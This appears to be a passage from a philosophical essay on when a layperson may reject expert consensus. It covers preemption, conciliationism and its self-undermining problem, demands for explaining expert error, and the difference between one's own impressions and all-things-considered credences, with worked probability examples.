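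Lackey replies that the rats' success doesn't require preemption. A person could weigh the expert's opinion against her own reasons, always find it weightier, and do just as well. She could do better still by following experts except when she knows they are wrong or finds what they say highly doubtful. But on yes-or-no questions, overruling the experts improves her record only if she is right more than half the times she does it. Scott Alexander would not have met that standard if he had sided with the cranks he read.

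Grundmann's argument in *Preemptive Authority* seems better. A good expert has usually already considered the layperson's evidence and much more. If the layperson adds that evidence again, she either counts it twice or weighs it less well than the expert did, and any resulting departure from the expert's judgment is probably a mistake. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, therefore treat the expert's belief as an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence. For example, if some widgets look red and a colleague tells you they are under a red light, you can no longer use their appearance to judge their colour.

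Grundmann says this argument applies only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert hasn't considered, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. So even on this view, an argument the experts have overlooked still counts. The view counts most against someone who has read a popular book and whose argument the specialists examined years ago.

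### Outrageous claims

Lackey's best-known objection concerns experts who say something absurd. Suppose I regard my pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells me that women are morally inferior to men. If his testimony replaces all my other reasons, I should believe him, despite massive evidence that he is wrong. I could not explain why the claim is outrageous, because it is outrageous only in light of the evidence I am supposed to have set aside.

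Zagzebski answers that I can stop regarding someone as an authority. If a doctor tells me to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of my life, I will trust my belief that I shouldn't more than my belief that she is a good guide to my health. Lackey objects that this is just weighing the evidence. Besides, members of a cult or a white supremacist group often find nothing outrageous in what their leaders say, so they would not withdraw their trust.

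Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. A reason that has lost all its weight can't be used against the authority, just as looking at the red widgets again and again doesn't show that your colleague was wrong about the light. But he thinks preemption removes only reasons that belong to the expert's field. A patient in terrible pain can reject a doctor's claim that she feels none, because she knows about her pain by introspection, not medicine. A layperson can also use *social evidence*, such as disagreement from most other experts. An expert's claim can still strike her as absurd because evidence can keep affecting how things seem after it has lost its rational force, as happens with optical illusions.

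He also denies that we should want to reject every outrageous claim. If you added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and held it at an even height, it would be 1.9 metres off the ground. Most people guess that it would almost touch. Someone who dismissed experts whenever they sounded absurd would have dismissed much of modern physics.

Grundmann's reply works well when the bad authority is a lone pastor or a rogue scientist. It doesn't help a person whose whole community recognizes the same bad authorities, since her social evidence supports trusting them. Lackey has since raised a further problem, in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, about experts who abuse the trust that preemption requires people to place in them.

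Her own proposal is to treat experts as advisers, as jurors do. Jurors hear experts from both sides and weigh their testimony with the other evidence instead of simply adopting one expert's conclusion. They can also consider whether an expert explains himself clearly and answers challenges. This approach gives the dissenter's argument some weight again, although the dissenter may still have to conclude that the experts' testimony outweighs it.

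For someone who rejects a consensus, the choice between these views may matter less than it seems. Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that Lackey's objection is strongest in the case of a single expert. It is hard to imagine the overwhelming majority of real experts agreeing on something obviously absurd, and if they did, perhaps we should believe them. He also thinks people below some threshold of competence do better to ignore their own judgment. Someone who can't read climate data, for example, will only make her estimate worse by trying to interpret it.

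Preemption gives no clear guidance when experts disagree, because two authorities can't both replace all my reasons. Worsnip reports an argument by Michael Huemer against going back to one's own judgment in such cases. If the experts can't settle a question, it is probably very hard, so a layperson has even less reason to expect to settle it herself. Huemer thinks she should suspend judgment instead.

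### Rejecting an argument one cannot fault

Alexander argues in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that someone who defers to the experts is entitled to reject a dissenter's argument even if she can't answer it. After reading Velikovsky and other cranks, he stopped letting arguments about ancient history change his mind, however convincing he found them.

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl similarly argues that a person can know an argument's conclusion is false even after she has studied the argument, found each step compelling and failed to locate a flaw. Clever arguments for false conclusions are common, and an amateur should expect to meet some whose flaws she can't find. Her failure to find a mistake is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Fantl thinks people should sometimes decline to engage with such arguments open-mindedly.

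Millar, in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*, goes further for settled science. He thinks laypeople have an obligation to avoid unnecessary exposure to articles, videos and lectures that contradict a clear scientific consensus. Experts are exempt because they can spot the errors. Millar contrasts his view with Neil Levy's, which is that people should avoid material that conflicts with what they already believe. On Levy's view, a climate sceptic should avoid the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whereas on Millar's she should avoid the sceptical articles.

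Anyone with a well-supported belief may reject an argument against it, even if they can't find the flaw. An expert may dismiss an amateur's proof without finding the error, and a layperson may dismiss a clever expert's argument for something she knows to be false. A dissenter therefore can't call the experts irrational merely because they haven't answered her argument. She may also reject their arguments without answering them, but only if she has strong support for her belief apart from the argument in dispute, and most dissenters don't have it.

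The experts may be perfectly reasonable to dismiss her argument without reading it, but their rejection then gives her no evidence about whether this argument has a flaw. She already knew that they rejected the conclusion. Grundmann's case for preemption also no longer applies, because it depends on the experts having considered her evidence.

### How much is the feeling of being convinced worth?

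Frances describes the "glow" of an argument that repeatedly seems sound, and notes that others have felt the same glow about arguments for the opposite conclusion. Psychologists have not measured how much more often arguments for true conclusions produce this glow than arguments for false ones, but they have studied several related habits.

People tend to accept claims they cannot check. Millar describes a 1993 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, who gave people statements about a fictional crime, each labelled as true or dubious, and then asked them to recommend a prison sentence. The dubious statements influenced the recommendations of participants who had to do a mildly demanding task while reading, despite the labels. The tendency has limits. Later work by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov found that people can automatically reject some statements labelled as false, if learning that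 the statement is false is itself informative. Gilbert's experiment is also a poor model for someone who has studied an argument for months, though a better one for someone listening to a podcast on an unfamiliar subject.

People also give others' opinions too little weight. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), participants estimated the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimates and could then revise their own. Their revised estimates stayed closer to their original ones than to the advice. The researchers' explanation is that people can examine their own reasons but not their adviser's. A layperson who knows her own argument in detail but knows the experts' opinion only as a percentage in a survey is in the same position. But the finding doesn't show that she should always move further toward the advice, because if she knows more than her adviser,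 she is right to discount it.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one works. Participants then rated their understanding lower than before. The drop was much smaller for knowledge of facts or film plots, so people seem to overrate their grasp of explanations in particular. A dissenter can try the exercise on her own argument. Passing it would show that she can state the argument, though not that it is sound.

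People who discover how little they understand may not change their views, either. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated earlier experiments that had suggested otherwise. Their participants also reported understanding policies less well after trying to explain them, but their political positions did not become more moderate.

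The most direct evidence on dissent comes from *Knowledge Overconfidence Is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (Light et al., 2022). Its five studies compared people's opposition to scientific consensus with how much they thought they knew and how well they did on knowledge tests. The studies covered seven issues, including vaccination and genetically modified food, as well as measures against COVID-19. The people most opposed to the consensus tended to know the least and to think they knew the most.

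A stranger who rejects a consensus and claims to understand the subject is therefore more likely to be overconfident than his manner suggests. But these are correlations among members of the public, most of whom have never read a technical paper on the issue. We can't use them to judge whether a dissenter who would score as well as the specialists is wrong, or to conclude that overconfidence caused anyone's dissent.

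A more useful experiment for her would be to give well-informed people sound and unsound arguments about questions they hadn't studied, then count how often each kind convinced them. That would estimate the ratio that the earlier calculation assumed was 4. Alexander's reading of rival cranks was a rough version of this, with himself as the only participant, and it gave him a reason to put his own ratio close to 1.

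## Is requiring an explanation a fair burden?

Under the *Explanation* demand, a dissenter who has read the experts' replies and thinks she can answer them still should not be confident that the experts are wrong until she can say how they came to be wrong. Some critics think hardly anyone could meet this demand. Others think anyone could, or that it turns discussions into quarrels about people. Philosophers also object that the conciliationist reasoning behind the demand seems to count against itself.

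### Errors that nobody can explain

The causes of a person's beliefs are often hidden, sometimes even from that person. A historian may reject Velikovsky's claims because of the archaeological record, because her supervisor despised him, or both, and she may not know which did more to convince her. An outsider who has only a survey of historians knows far less about why they reject his claims.

People can also discover an error long before they find its cause. If a bridge collapses, we know immediately that the engineers who called it safe were wrong, but an inquiry may need two years to find out why.

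This is a good objection to demanding an explanation in every case. The earlier calculation supports it, since a reader with a near-proof reached a credence of 0.92 without explaining the experts' error. But most dissenters have no outside evidence that the experts went wrong, such as a collapsed bridge. They have only their own argument, and blaming the experts for every unexplained disagreement leads to absurd results.

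Martin Justin, in *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025), illustrates this with two copy-editors, you and Rory, who are equally good as far as you know. You count 76 mistakes in an article and she counts 70. Suppose that whenever the two of you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements you would expect to have won about seventy, and would conclude that you are the better copy-editor, without having checked a single answer. (The argument is originally Adam Elga's.)

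The philosopher David Enoch accepts this risk. As Justin reports, Enoch thinks people can only start from their own beliefs. So you have to weigh the fact that there are 76 mistakes against Rory's belief that there are 70, and you may lower your opinion of her reliability more than your opinion of your own. Justin replies that a disagreement can be evidence of your slip or of hers, but not both. One of his own examples shows that this isn't quite right. In it, you and Rory agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree the other 10%, with each of you right in half of the disagreements. Each of you has a 15% chance of being wrong before you compare answers and a 50% chance once you find that you disagree. The disagreement therefore counts against both of you, and Enoch still needs a reason to count it more heavily against Rory.

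A dissenter can sometimes test whether experts disagree with him because they have read more, without guessing at anyone's psychology. In *The Anti-Hansonian Heuristic*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes his disagreements with specialists who know, for example, much more of the recent antitrust research than he does. He grants that they have seen evidence he hasn't, then asks them what he would conclude if he had read everything they have. He says that nine times out of ten they admit he would still disagree, which suggests that their extra reading is not the source of the dispute. The other time they insist he would change his mind, and if he trusts them, he adjusts his belief at once. He can also check their predictions occasionally by asking for the evidence and seeing whether he reacts as they said he would.

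Caplan can easily ask specialists whether he would still disagree with them after studying their material, and it is worth asking, but their usual answer is less reassuring than he suggests. A specialist who says "you'd still disagree" may mean that Caplan is stubborn. Many biologists would probably say the same to a committed creationist. Caplan admits that he deliberately ignores how many smart people persistently disagree with him, and that his method lets each person keep treating his own starting point as special. He could learn more by also asking what an intelligent reader who began undecided would conclude from the same material.

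### Explanations that anybody can invent

A dissenter who looks for a bias among the experts will nearly always find one, as Hanson complained in *Contrarian Excuses*. Suppose the earlier reader, who gives a probability of 0.3 to a distortion in the field, looks for a plausible story about bias. If she would find one in 95% of distorted fields and 90% of sound ones, finding one raises the probability of distortion only to 0.31, and her credence in *P* stays at 0.53. Now suppose she instead runs a real test, such as comparing studies by who paid for them, and that the test would be positive in 80% of distorted fields and 10% of sound ones. A positive result raises the probability of distortion from 0.3 to 0.77 and her credence in *P* to 0.68.

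A good explanation therefore has to make predictions that could turn out false. If historians reject Velikovsky because they resent outsiders, they should reject other outsiders too. Michael Ventris was an architect, yet most specialists accepted his decipherment of Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, within a few years of its announcement in 1952. One case doesn't refute the accusation, but anyone who makes it should look for such cases.

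The other side can offer explanations too. Suppose the book that convinced the reader flatters her politics, so that it would have convinced her with probability 0.6 even if *P* were false. The ratio for her argument then falls from 4 to 4/3. If she also knows of the funding distortion from the earlier example, which brings the experts' ratio to 2/3, her credence is 0.47, a little below where she started. If she accounts for her own bias and the experts have none, her credence is 0.13. A dissenter who looks for bias only in the experts will overestimate the strength of her case.

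Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* is the best-known attack on modesty, but he does not claim that a good argument is always enough. According to *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson's 2017 review, Yudkowsky thinks it is close to crazy to expect one's beliefs to be much more accurate than prices in a competitive financial market. He is more willing to disagree with institutions when he can show that their incentives are broken. So his case for disagreeing with a field depends a good deal on an account of why it fails.

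He says readers can hope to succeed as contrarians in three ways. At most twice in a lifetime, they might substantially improve on civilization's knowledge of something after years of effort. About once a year, they might combine existing contrarian ideas into something that works better for them than the standard advice. In many cases, they can pick the right side in an ongoing expert dispute, if they can follow the arguments and see good signs of which side is more trustworthy.

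Hanson thinks broken institutions explain the yearly success, because a person solving her own problem can ignore incentives that her advisers can't. But to pick winners among experts regularly, she would have to be more *meta-rational* than they are, meaning better at aiming for accuracy and at understanding what disagreement implies. Yudkowsky's evidence that he is unusually meta-rational includes his knowledge of Bayes's rule and his practice at avoiding errors such as the sunk-cost fallacy. He adds that in many experiments about 10% of undergraduates don't show a given bias, and that joining the top 10% of undergraduates isn't daunting. But the students who escape one bias may not be the ones who escape another. Hanson's more basic objection is that Yudkowsky offers no data showing that people with his kind of training judge disputes more accurately, let alone by enough to justify so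 much disagreement.

Yudkowsky also compares himself to someone who is awake and can know it, even though dreamers don't know they are dreaming. This resembles Kelly's defence of the person who has read the evidence correctly. Hanson grants that some people may really see signs of their own good judgment that others lack or neglect, but he asks how anyone can tell that she isn't the one neglecting them.

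Hanson guesses that Yudkowsky thinks he and his associates differ from other people mainly in caring more about the truth. Partisans in many disputes say this about themselves, and most of them must be wrong. Yudkowsky gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped found, as an example of an organization that can do better than academia. He argues that it avoids academia's incentives by relying on individual donors. A critic could reply that donors create incentives too.

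Hanson concedes to the cynics that if eminent experts tend to deny that their institutions are broken, and other people are reluctant to contradict them, then people who are willing to say the institutions are broken will be right more often on that point. This helps a dissenter whose claim is about the institutions much more than one whose claim is about ancient history.

### Changing the subject to the people

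C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, coined the term *Bulverism* for the habit of explaining how someone came to be wrong without first showing that he is wrong. Requiring dissenters to explain expert error seems to encourage this habit. For example, a dissenter who wants to discuss the chronology of Egypt would also have to discuss the careers of Egyptologists.

Whether this is a fault depends on whether the Egyptologists' arguments or only their opinions are being cited. If one of them gives an argument about pottery, her motives have no bearing on whether it is sound. If someone cites only her opinion, how much weight it deserves depends on how reliable she is, and a question about her incentives is like the cross-examination of a witness. The person who cited the experts, not the dissenter, changed the subject to their reliability.

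In the worked example, even a bias that made the experts' verdict worthless only returned the reader to the 0.8 that her argument had given her. Treating their bias as further evidence for *P*, and so ending above 0.8, would be Bulverism.

Requiring an explanation can still damage a discussion. People who are told they are wrong often take it to mean that they are stupid, and attributing the error to their motives makes this worse. But many explanations are not insulting. A dissenter can suggest that the experts have not seen a document, or that they all learned the same mistake from a textbook. These explanations are usually easier to check than claims about motives.

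### Strong modesty

Some writers would ask for more than an explanation. Gregory Lewis (2017) argues that a person's considered credence should be the one an idealized expert consensus implies, whatever her own convictions. He calls this view strong modesty and defends it in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay much discussed among effective altruists.

He begins with Adam and Beatrice, who are perfect epistemic peers and disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They argue until each knows every consideration the other relies on, but Adam's credence that it is an oak is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider called Oliver, who knows only this, has no reason to favour either of them, so his best estimate is about 0.6. Adam also knows that he and Beatrice are equally reliable. Holding one of the two opinions himself gives him no evidence about the tree, so he should move to 0.6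 too.

Lewis says that this kind of modesty leads to predictably better performance. We can check this by scoring each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where true is 1, false is 0, and lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while the compromise of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it isn't an oak, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the compromise scores 0.36. In both cases the compromise does better than following one of them at random would on average. It never beats the better of the two, but to justify keeping his own credence on those grounds, Adam would need some way of knowing that he was the better one.

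The argument works well for two people who have agreed in advance that they are equals. It is much harder to extend it to a rule about consensus, because someone has to decide who the experts are. *How modest should you be*, a later forum post, argues that arguments should sometimes affect our credences, even if only by changing whom we count as peers and superiors. Under strong modesty, a person's view of free trade should not depend on how good she finds the arguments for it. But if an economist defends free trade with an obvious fallacy, it would be strange not to trust his views on trade a little less. Christensen's Independence principle would allow this only if she could spot the fallacy without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

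Lewis's rule also leaves room for explanations of error, because it refers to an "idealized" consensus. A dissenter who can show that funding distorts a field can say that she is following the idealized consensus, which differs from the actual one. Strong modesty then becomes a strict version of the *Explanation* demand rather than an alternative to it.

Gregory Lewis accepted something like this when he discussed the essay with its critics. He said a person may bet against expert opinion if experts in many fields are poorly placed to find the truth and she can reliably tell which fields those are. He doubted that Yudkowsky and his readers could do this reliably. He credited them with one large success, on AI, and little else. He thought the examples in *Inadequate Equilibria* were weak, because one was a medical treatment tried on a single person and another was a criticism of the Bank of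 Japan that Yudkowsky had taken from a recognized authority. He also noted that academic decision theorists who had looked at the decision theory developed in Yudkowsky's circle were lukewarm or scathing about it. Lewis found it somewhat more compelling that there was no breakthrough than that their field was too unhealthy to recognize one.

### Attention in place of deference

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long opposed modesty, rejects this burden in *Against Modesty's Bailey* (2026), his piece on an old quarrel between Yudkowsky and Leopold Aschenbrenner over AI forecasts. He agrees that other people's opinions are evidence, but denies that a person must be able to cite specific information the experts lack before disagreeing with them by much. He thinks deference is for people who can't give a question enough attention, which is most people most of the time. Someone who has studied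 the question and understood the arguments, he argues, can and should use her own judgment, even if the experts know more, outnumber her and are perhaps cleverer.

He adds that her understanding can be partial. A sports fan who knows far less than a coach may still see that the coach is mishandling one part of the game. Similarly, a person can know that a consensus estimate is too high even if she can't produce an equally accurate one herself.

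Mowshowitz ends with ten reasons for disagreeing with experts, and most of them concern why the experts hold or express their view. His position may therefore not be a defence of *Argument alone*, although it sounds like one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| You know something they don't, or have special reason to trust key information | First-order evidence |
| You have given something relevant more attention than they have | Standing |
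| They have not understood or allowed for your reasons | Explanation of error |
| You checked their reasoning and it is bad | First-order evidence |
| Their reasoning is very poor or obviously motivated | Partly first-order, partly explanation |
| Biases, such as a wish to say what is socially acceptable, affect the consensus | Explanation of error |
| People copied one another, or the message changed as it spread | Explanation of error |
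| They would say the same thing even if it were false | Explanation of error |
| They seem to be lying | Explanation of what they say, but not of an error |
| People demand deference to these experts and not to others | Objection to the demand for deference |

The most useful reason is that the experts would say the same thing even if it were false, because this is exactly what an explanation has to show before their rejection can be ignored. That experts copy one another is a weaker reason, since it leaves a few independent opinions that still count.

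Mowshowitz also says that an informed person's sincere opinion can stop being evidence once you have thought enough about the claim and about "why that person thinks" it. His own condition for ignoring experts therefore includes an explanation. It also states the screening-off idea better than Yudkowsky's equation, which includes only the argument.

Mowshowitz does not say how a person can tell that she has thought enough. Scott Alexander went through several rounds of rebuttals about Velikovsky, and each one changed his mind. Mowshowitz warns against deciding that people are not your peers merely because they disagree with you, and suggests judging them by the quality of their arguments instead. But if you judge that quality by the reasoning in dispute, you may still be dismissing them because they disagree with you. His suggestion that people look at records of testable predictions is safer,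 because it gives them *Standing* that doesn't depend on the present argument.

### A view that tells its believers to doubt it

Many able philosophers, including Kelly, reject conciliationism, so conciliationists should apparently lose confidence in their own view. Strong modesty has the same problem. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of Gregory Lewis's essay, asked what happens if the experts on how to form beliefs think that some people should not always be strongly modest. Anyone who defers to those experts would then have to stop deferring.

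Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, argued that the problem makes conciliationism incoherent, not just embarrassing. Gausselin describes Elga's example in *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*. The magazine *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow the advice of another magazine, *Smart Shopper*, which tells them to buy only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of this advice. Likewise, conciliationism may imply that you should move halfway towards a colleague's view. If you have also deferred to philosophers who think you should stand firm, it seems to imply that you should stay where you are.

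Strictly speaking, the contradiction follows only if, as Gausselin explains, you must also bring your beliefs into line with your opinion about which beliefs are rational. This is the ban on epistemic akrasia that Titelbaum relied on. Littlejohn replies to Elga that a person can suspend judgment about conciliationism while still giving ground to peers on other subjects. This differs from buying only X and only Y, which is impossible.

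Elga's own solution is a partly conciliatory view, on which people should give ground on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement. Exempting the view from itself looks like special pleading, so Elga imagines a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* rates toasters rigorously and yet always ranks itself as the best consumer magazine. The editors answer that they have to rank themselves first, because they can't consistently recommend a toaster while saying that a magazine with contrary recommendations gives better advice.

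Christensen, although a conciliationist, finds Elga's exemption hard to square with the reasons for being one. He describes Twyla, who follows Elga's rule. She has only modest confidence in her view of Newcomb's Problem, because experts are divided, but is fully confident in her theory of disagreement however many experts reject it. Philosophers use much the same kind of thinking to reach their theories of rationality and their views on Newcomb's Problem. If that thinking is unreliable in one case, it is unreliable in the other, and Twyla should wonder how she alone got it right. Christensen also thinks that consistency requires less than Elga supposes. David Lewis, whose work inspired Elga's reply, required only that a method's results be at least as accurate as those of its rivals by the method's own estimates. This doesn't require certainty that the method is the rational one.

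The exemption would still leave some difficulties of this kind. Gausselin describes Tom, who has a credence of 0.9 that Jimmy is his peer and has given ground to him in a philosophical dispute. Jimmy then says he is Tom's inferior, with a credence of only 0.1 that they are peers. If Tom splits the difference at 0.5, he loses his reason for giving ground, and perhaps also his reason for listening when Jimmy calls himself inferior. This second disagreement is about Jimmy, not conciliationism, so exempting conciliationism doesn't help. A deferential layperson is in a similar position when experts advise the public to think for itself.

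### No hope, and more hope

Jonathan Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, argues that nobody will ever solve the problem in a way conciliationists can accept. Any solution will depend on premises that other philosophers dispute, and a conciliationist must suspend judgment about those premises, so she can't use them to defend her view. For example, Elga's solution assumes that every fundamental method must exempt itself and that conciliationism is fundamental. Both conciliationists and their opponents have attacked his argument. He could exempt these premises as well, but he would need an argument for doing so, which philosophers would also dispute.

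Dixon grants that none of this shows conciliationism to be false, but he still concludes that people should disbelieve it. His principle is that you should give up a theory as probably false if you are not justified in believing it and have good reason to think you almost certainly never will be. This step is doubtful. Nobody will ever be justified in believing that the number of birds alive at noon on 1 January 1500 was even, or that it was odd. If the principle applied to such claims, we would have to disbelieve both, although one of them is true.

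Justin answers Dixon by replacing belief and suspension of judgment with credences. If peers average their credences and most of them have a high credence in conciliationism, a conciliationist may remain fairly confident of it afterward. With eight peers at 0.9 and two at 0.1, for example, the average is 0.74. Dixon anticipated such a reply and thinks these cases are unusual. Gausselin notes that Christensen wrote in 2009 that philosophers were divided roughly evenly over the view. Five peers at 0.9 and five at 0.1 would average 0.5. Justin has therefore shown that conciliationists could apply their view to itself and remain confident of it, but not that they can do so today.

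Justin disputes one of the main premises of Dixon's own argument, so a consistent conciliationist would have to suspend judgment about that premise too. Dixon is not a conciliationist and can go on believing it, but he can't expect a conciliationist to. Weintraub (2023) points out in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?* that many views about the significance of disagreement, not just conciliationism, undermine themselves to some extent. Kelly's total evidence view, for instance, gives some weight to peers' opinions, so his critics' disagreement should make him a little less sure of it.

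### Modini

In 2026 Christensen offered a different answer. He accepts that modest people should sometimes lose confidence in the theory that they should be modest, but argues that they can rationally remain modest.

His example is Modini, a beginning philosophy student. When she thinks directly about Newcomb's Problem, she is 0.95 confident that one should take both boxes. She then learns that a little over 70% of decision theorists agree and over 20% would take only one box, so she lowers her credence to 0.75. She also believes that a rational person responds this way. Then she meets some senior students who hold that rational people trust their own minds and never let evidence of their own fallibility influence them. Modini has good reason to think the seniors know more about rationality than she does, so she comes to think that they are probably right, but she keeps her credence at 0.75.

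Modini now thinks her credence is probably irrational, yet she still holds it, which makes her epistemically akratic. She defends this to one of the seniors by saying that ignoring evidence of her own fallibility would leave her with inaccurate beliefs, and that she would rather have accurate beliefs than rational ones.

Christensen likes this reply but doesn't think every modest person can use it, because it depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose the seniors persuade another student, Armod, to measure inaccuracy by the plain distance between a credence and the truth. Armod also has a credence of 0.75 in taking both boxes. He should expect that credence to miss the truth by 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375, and a credence of 0.95 to miss it by only 0.275. With squared distances, 0.75 does better than 0.95, with an expected inaccuracy of about 0.19 rather than 0.23. But Armod might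 reasonably defer to the seniors about measurement, or might never have heard of squared distances. In either case, he can't defend himself as Modini did.

Christensen concludes that Armod can believe the seniors when they tell him his credence is irrational and still keep it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, it is rational to be 0.6 confident of heads, whatever theory of accuracy one accepts. Evidence that a belief is irrational usually matters because it is also evidence of a mistake. For example, someone who learns that he was hypoxic during a calculation should doubt the answer even if he has no concept of rationality. The seniors call Armod's credence irrational because he listened to other people, which gives him no new reason to think that he has misjudged Newcomb's Problem.

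The seniors' theory is an easier case because it has so little to do with truth. The harder case is conciliationists' actual disagreement with people like Kelly. If someone with a credence of 0.75 begins to suspect that the right-reasons view is correct, she must also suspect that her credence doesn't match what the arguments support, and that does sound like a reason to change it. But she doesn't know which way to move it. She thinks the arguments support 0.95, but she has reason to distrust that judgment, and if she misread them, the right credence might be 0.2. So she can still reasonably stay near 0.75, though with less comfort than Modini.

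### The narrower demand

Someone can ask dissenters for an explanation without accepting conciliationism in full. A narrower demand is that a dissenter should lower her confidence in a claim unless she has testable grounds for thinking that specialists would probably have rejected it even if it were true. This demand applies only when most specialists in the field reject the claim, there is independent evidence that they are reliable on such questions, and the dissenter has neither a near-proof nor *Standing*.

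Defenders of this demand don't currently have to explain why Kelly went wrong, because philosophers have reached no consensus about disagreement and have no record of settled answers that would show they are reliable about it. If philosophers one day agreed that the demand was mistaken, and had earned the kind of trust that astronomers have, its defenders would have to explain why those philosophers went wrong or become less confident in the demand. They might still ask dissenters for explanations, as Modini kept listening to decision theorists.

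## Believing, defending and acting on a dissenting view

The narrower demand limits how confident a dissenter may be, but it doesn't settle whether she may argue for her claim or act on it. In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett separates these questions with the example of Holly, one of fifty doctors who treat and research an illness. They can prescribe drug X or drug Y, but no patient can safely take both. The data are inconclusive. Forty-five of the doctors think X works better, while Holly and four others think Y does. In past disputes of this kind, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten.

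Barnett says that Holly should give her patients X. But it may still make sense for her to study Y. The group will probably learn faster if a few members study the less popular drug, and these doctors do their best research on whichever drug seems better to them.

To be confident in Y, or to prescribe it, Holly would need a reason to discount her colleagues' verdict, such as evidence that they would have preferred X even if Y were better. She can study Y or argue for it at a conference without explaining their error, as long as her argument is good enough to give Y a reasonable chance of being the better drug.

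### Own impressions and all-things-considered credences

A person's *own impression* is what she would believe from the arguments alone, as she reads them. Her *all-things-considered credence* is what she believes after taking other people's opinions into account. Holly's own impression favours Y, but her all-things-considered credence that Y is better should be about 0.1.

*Six Roles for Inclination* calls the impression an "inclination" and gives the example of someone who gets 3 on a maths problem and then finds 4 in the answer key. He checks his work twice more and still gets 3. He now believes that the answer is 4, so he must also believe that the problem itself supports 4. His impression that the answer is 3 is therefore the verdict he reaches when he sets the answer key aside, not a belief about what the evidence supports. A juror similarly sets aside a video that the judge has ruled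 inadmissible.

It often matters whether a person reports their initial judgment or the opinion they hold after considering other people's views. Suppose two equally good doctors reach opposite diagnoses and then compare notes. One modestly suspends judgment, while the other keeps his diagnosis. A patient who hears only their final opinions will side with the stubborn doctor, although the two diagnoses should cancel out. The modest doctor's final opinion already takes account of her colleague's diagnosis, so the patient counts it twice.

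The distortion can get worse with more people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora independently study a claim, each starting with a credence of 0.5. Ana's evidence favours the claim by four to one, while Ben's and Cora's each count against it by four to one. If they report their own impressions, an outsider can multiply the odds (4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/4) and get a credence of 0.2. Now suppose they speak in turn, and each adjusts to the earlier speakers as if their reports were independent.

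| | Own impression | Adjusted report |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cora | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Outsider who combines the three | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Two of the three found evidence against the claim, yet the outsider ends up as confident in it as Ana is, because he has counted her evidence four times, Ben's twice and Cora's once. He could correct for this if he knew who had listened to whom, but people rarely keep track of that.

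A survey of experts' beliefs may have the same problem, because some experts will have adjusted their answers to their colleagues' views. A dissenter can reasonably ask whether a survey measured impressions or adjusted beliefs. She can also help by reporting her own impression and labelling it as one. Gregory Lewis defends a strong form of modesty, which gives her impression almost no weight in her final credence, but even he thinks the impression is usually more useful to publish than the credence.

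Deference can make a group less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Barnett imagines a team of five that answers yes-or-no logic problems by majority vote. Vi is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, and their errors are independent. A player who gets "yes" and sees Vi vote "no" should give "yes" a credence of only 0.25. But the team is right about 93% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, and only 90% of the time if everyone copies Vi.

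This comparison doesn't quite show that a single player should vote for her own answer. With these numbers, one player can copy Vi without lowering the team's accuracy. Accuracy falls when a second player copies her too, because Vi's answer then always has three votes. If Vi were right only 85% of the time, even one copier would lower the team's accuracy from about 92% to 90%.

### Defending a view one thinks is probably false

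Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly in relation to their own work. If conciliationism is true, most of them can't rationally believe the controversial theories they defend. What attitude should they take to those theories instead?

Barnett discusses Sanford Goldberg's suggestion that philosophers can *speculate*. Someone who speculates that a theory is true thinks it more likely than not, but admits that the total evidence isn't strong enough for belief. This works best when a field has two camps of about the same size. If three theories of ethics are equally popular, a conciliationist can't give any of them a probability of much more than a third. Barnett considers a weaker version, on which a speculator need only think her theory more likely than each rival. But even this doesn't cover someone who rejects a consensus and gives the experts' opinion its full weight, because she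 will usually think the consensus view more likely than her own.

Barnett's own proposal does cover her. He imagines Pat, who finds the arguments for physicalism (roughly, the view that everything is physical) convincing at a time when most specialists agree with her. Later, most of them become dualists, who think the mind is something beyond the physical. Pat studies their new arguments and finds them weak. If she had to bet, perhaps she should now bet on dualism. But it would be strange for her to become a dualist just because most specialists have, while the arguments still seem to her to favour physicalism. Barnett concludes that the view she defends should depend on how the evidence looks to her when she sets aside whether her colleagues agree.

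Such a view can still be irrational. Suppose Basil and Sage work on a logic problem after taking a drug that makes them wrong half the time. Basil solves it correctly, while Sage loses track of a negation and gets the opposite answer. Both should have a credence of 0.5 in their own answer, but if they set aside what they know about the drug, only Basil's inclination is rational. This preserves something of Kelly's right-reasons view, because reading the evidence correctly makes it rational to hold a view in Barnett's sense, even when it doesn't justify confidence.

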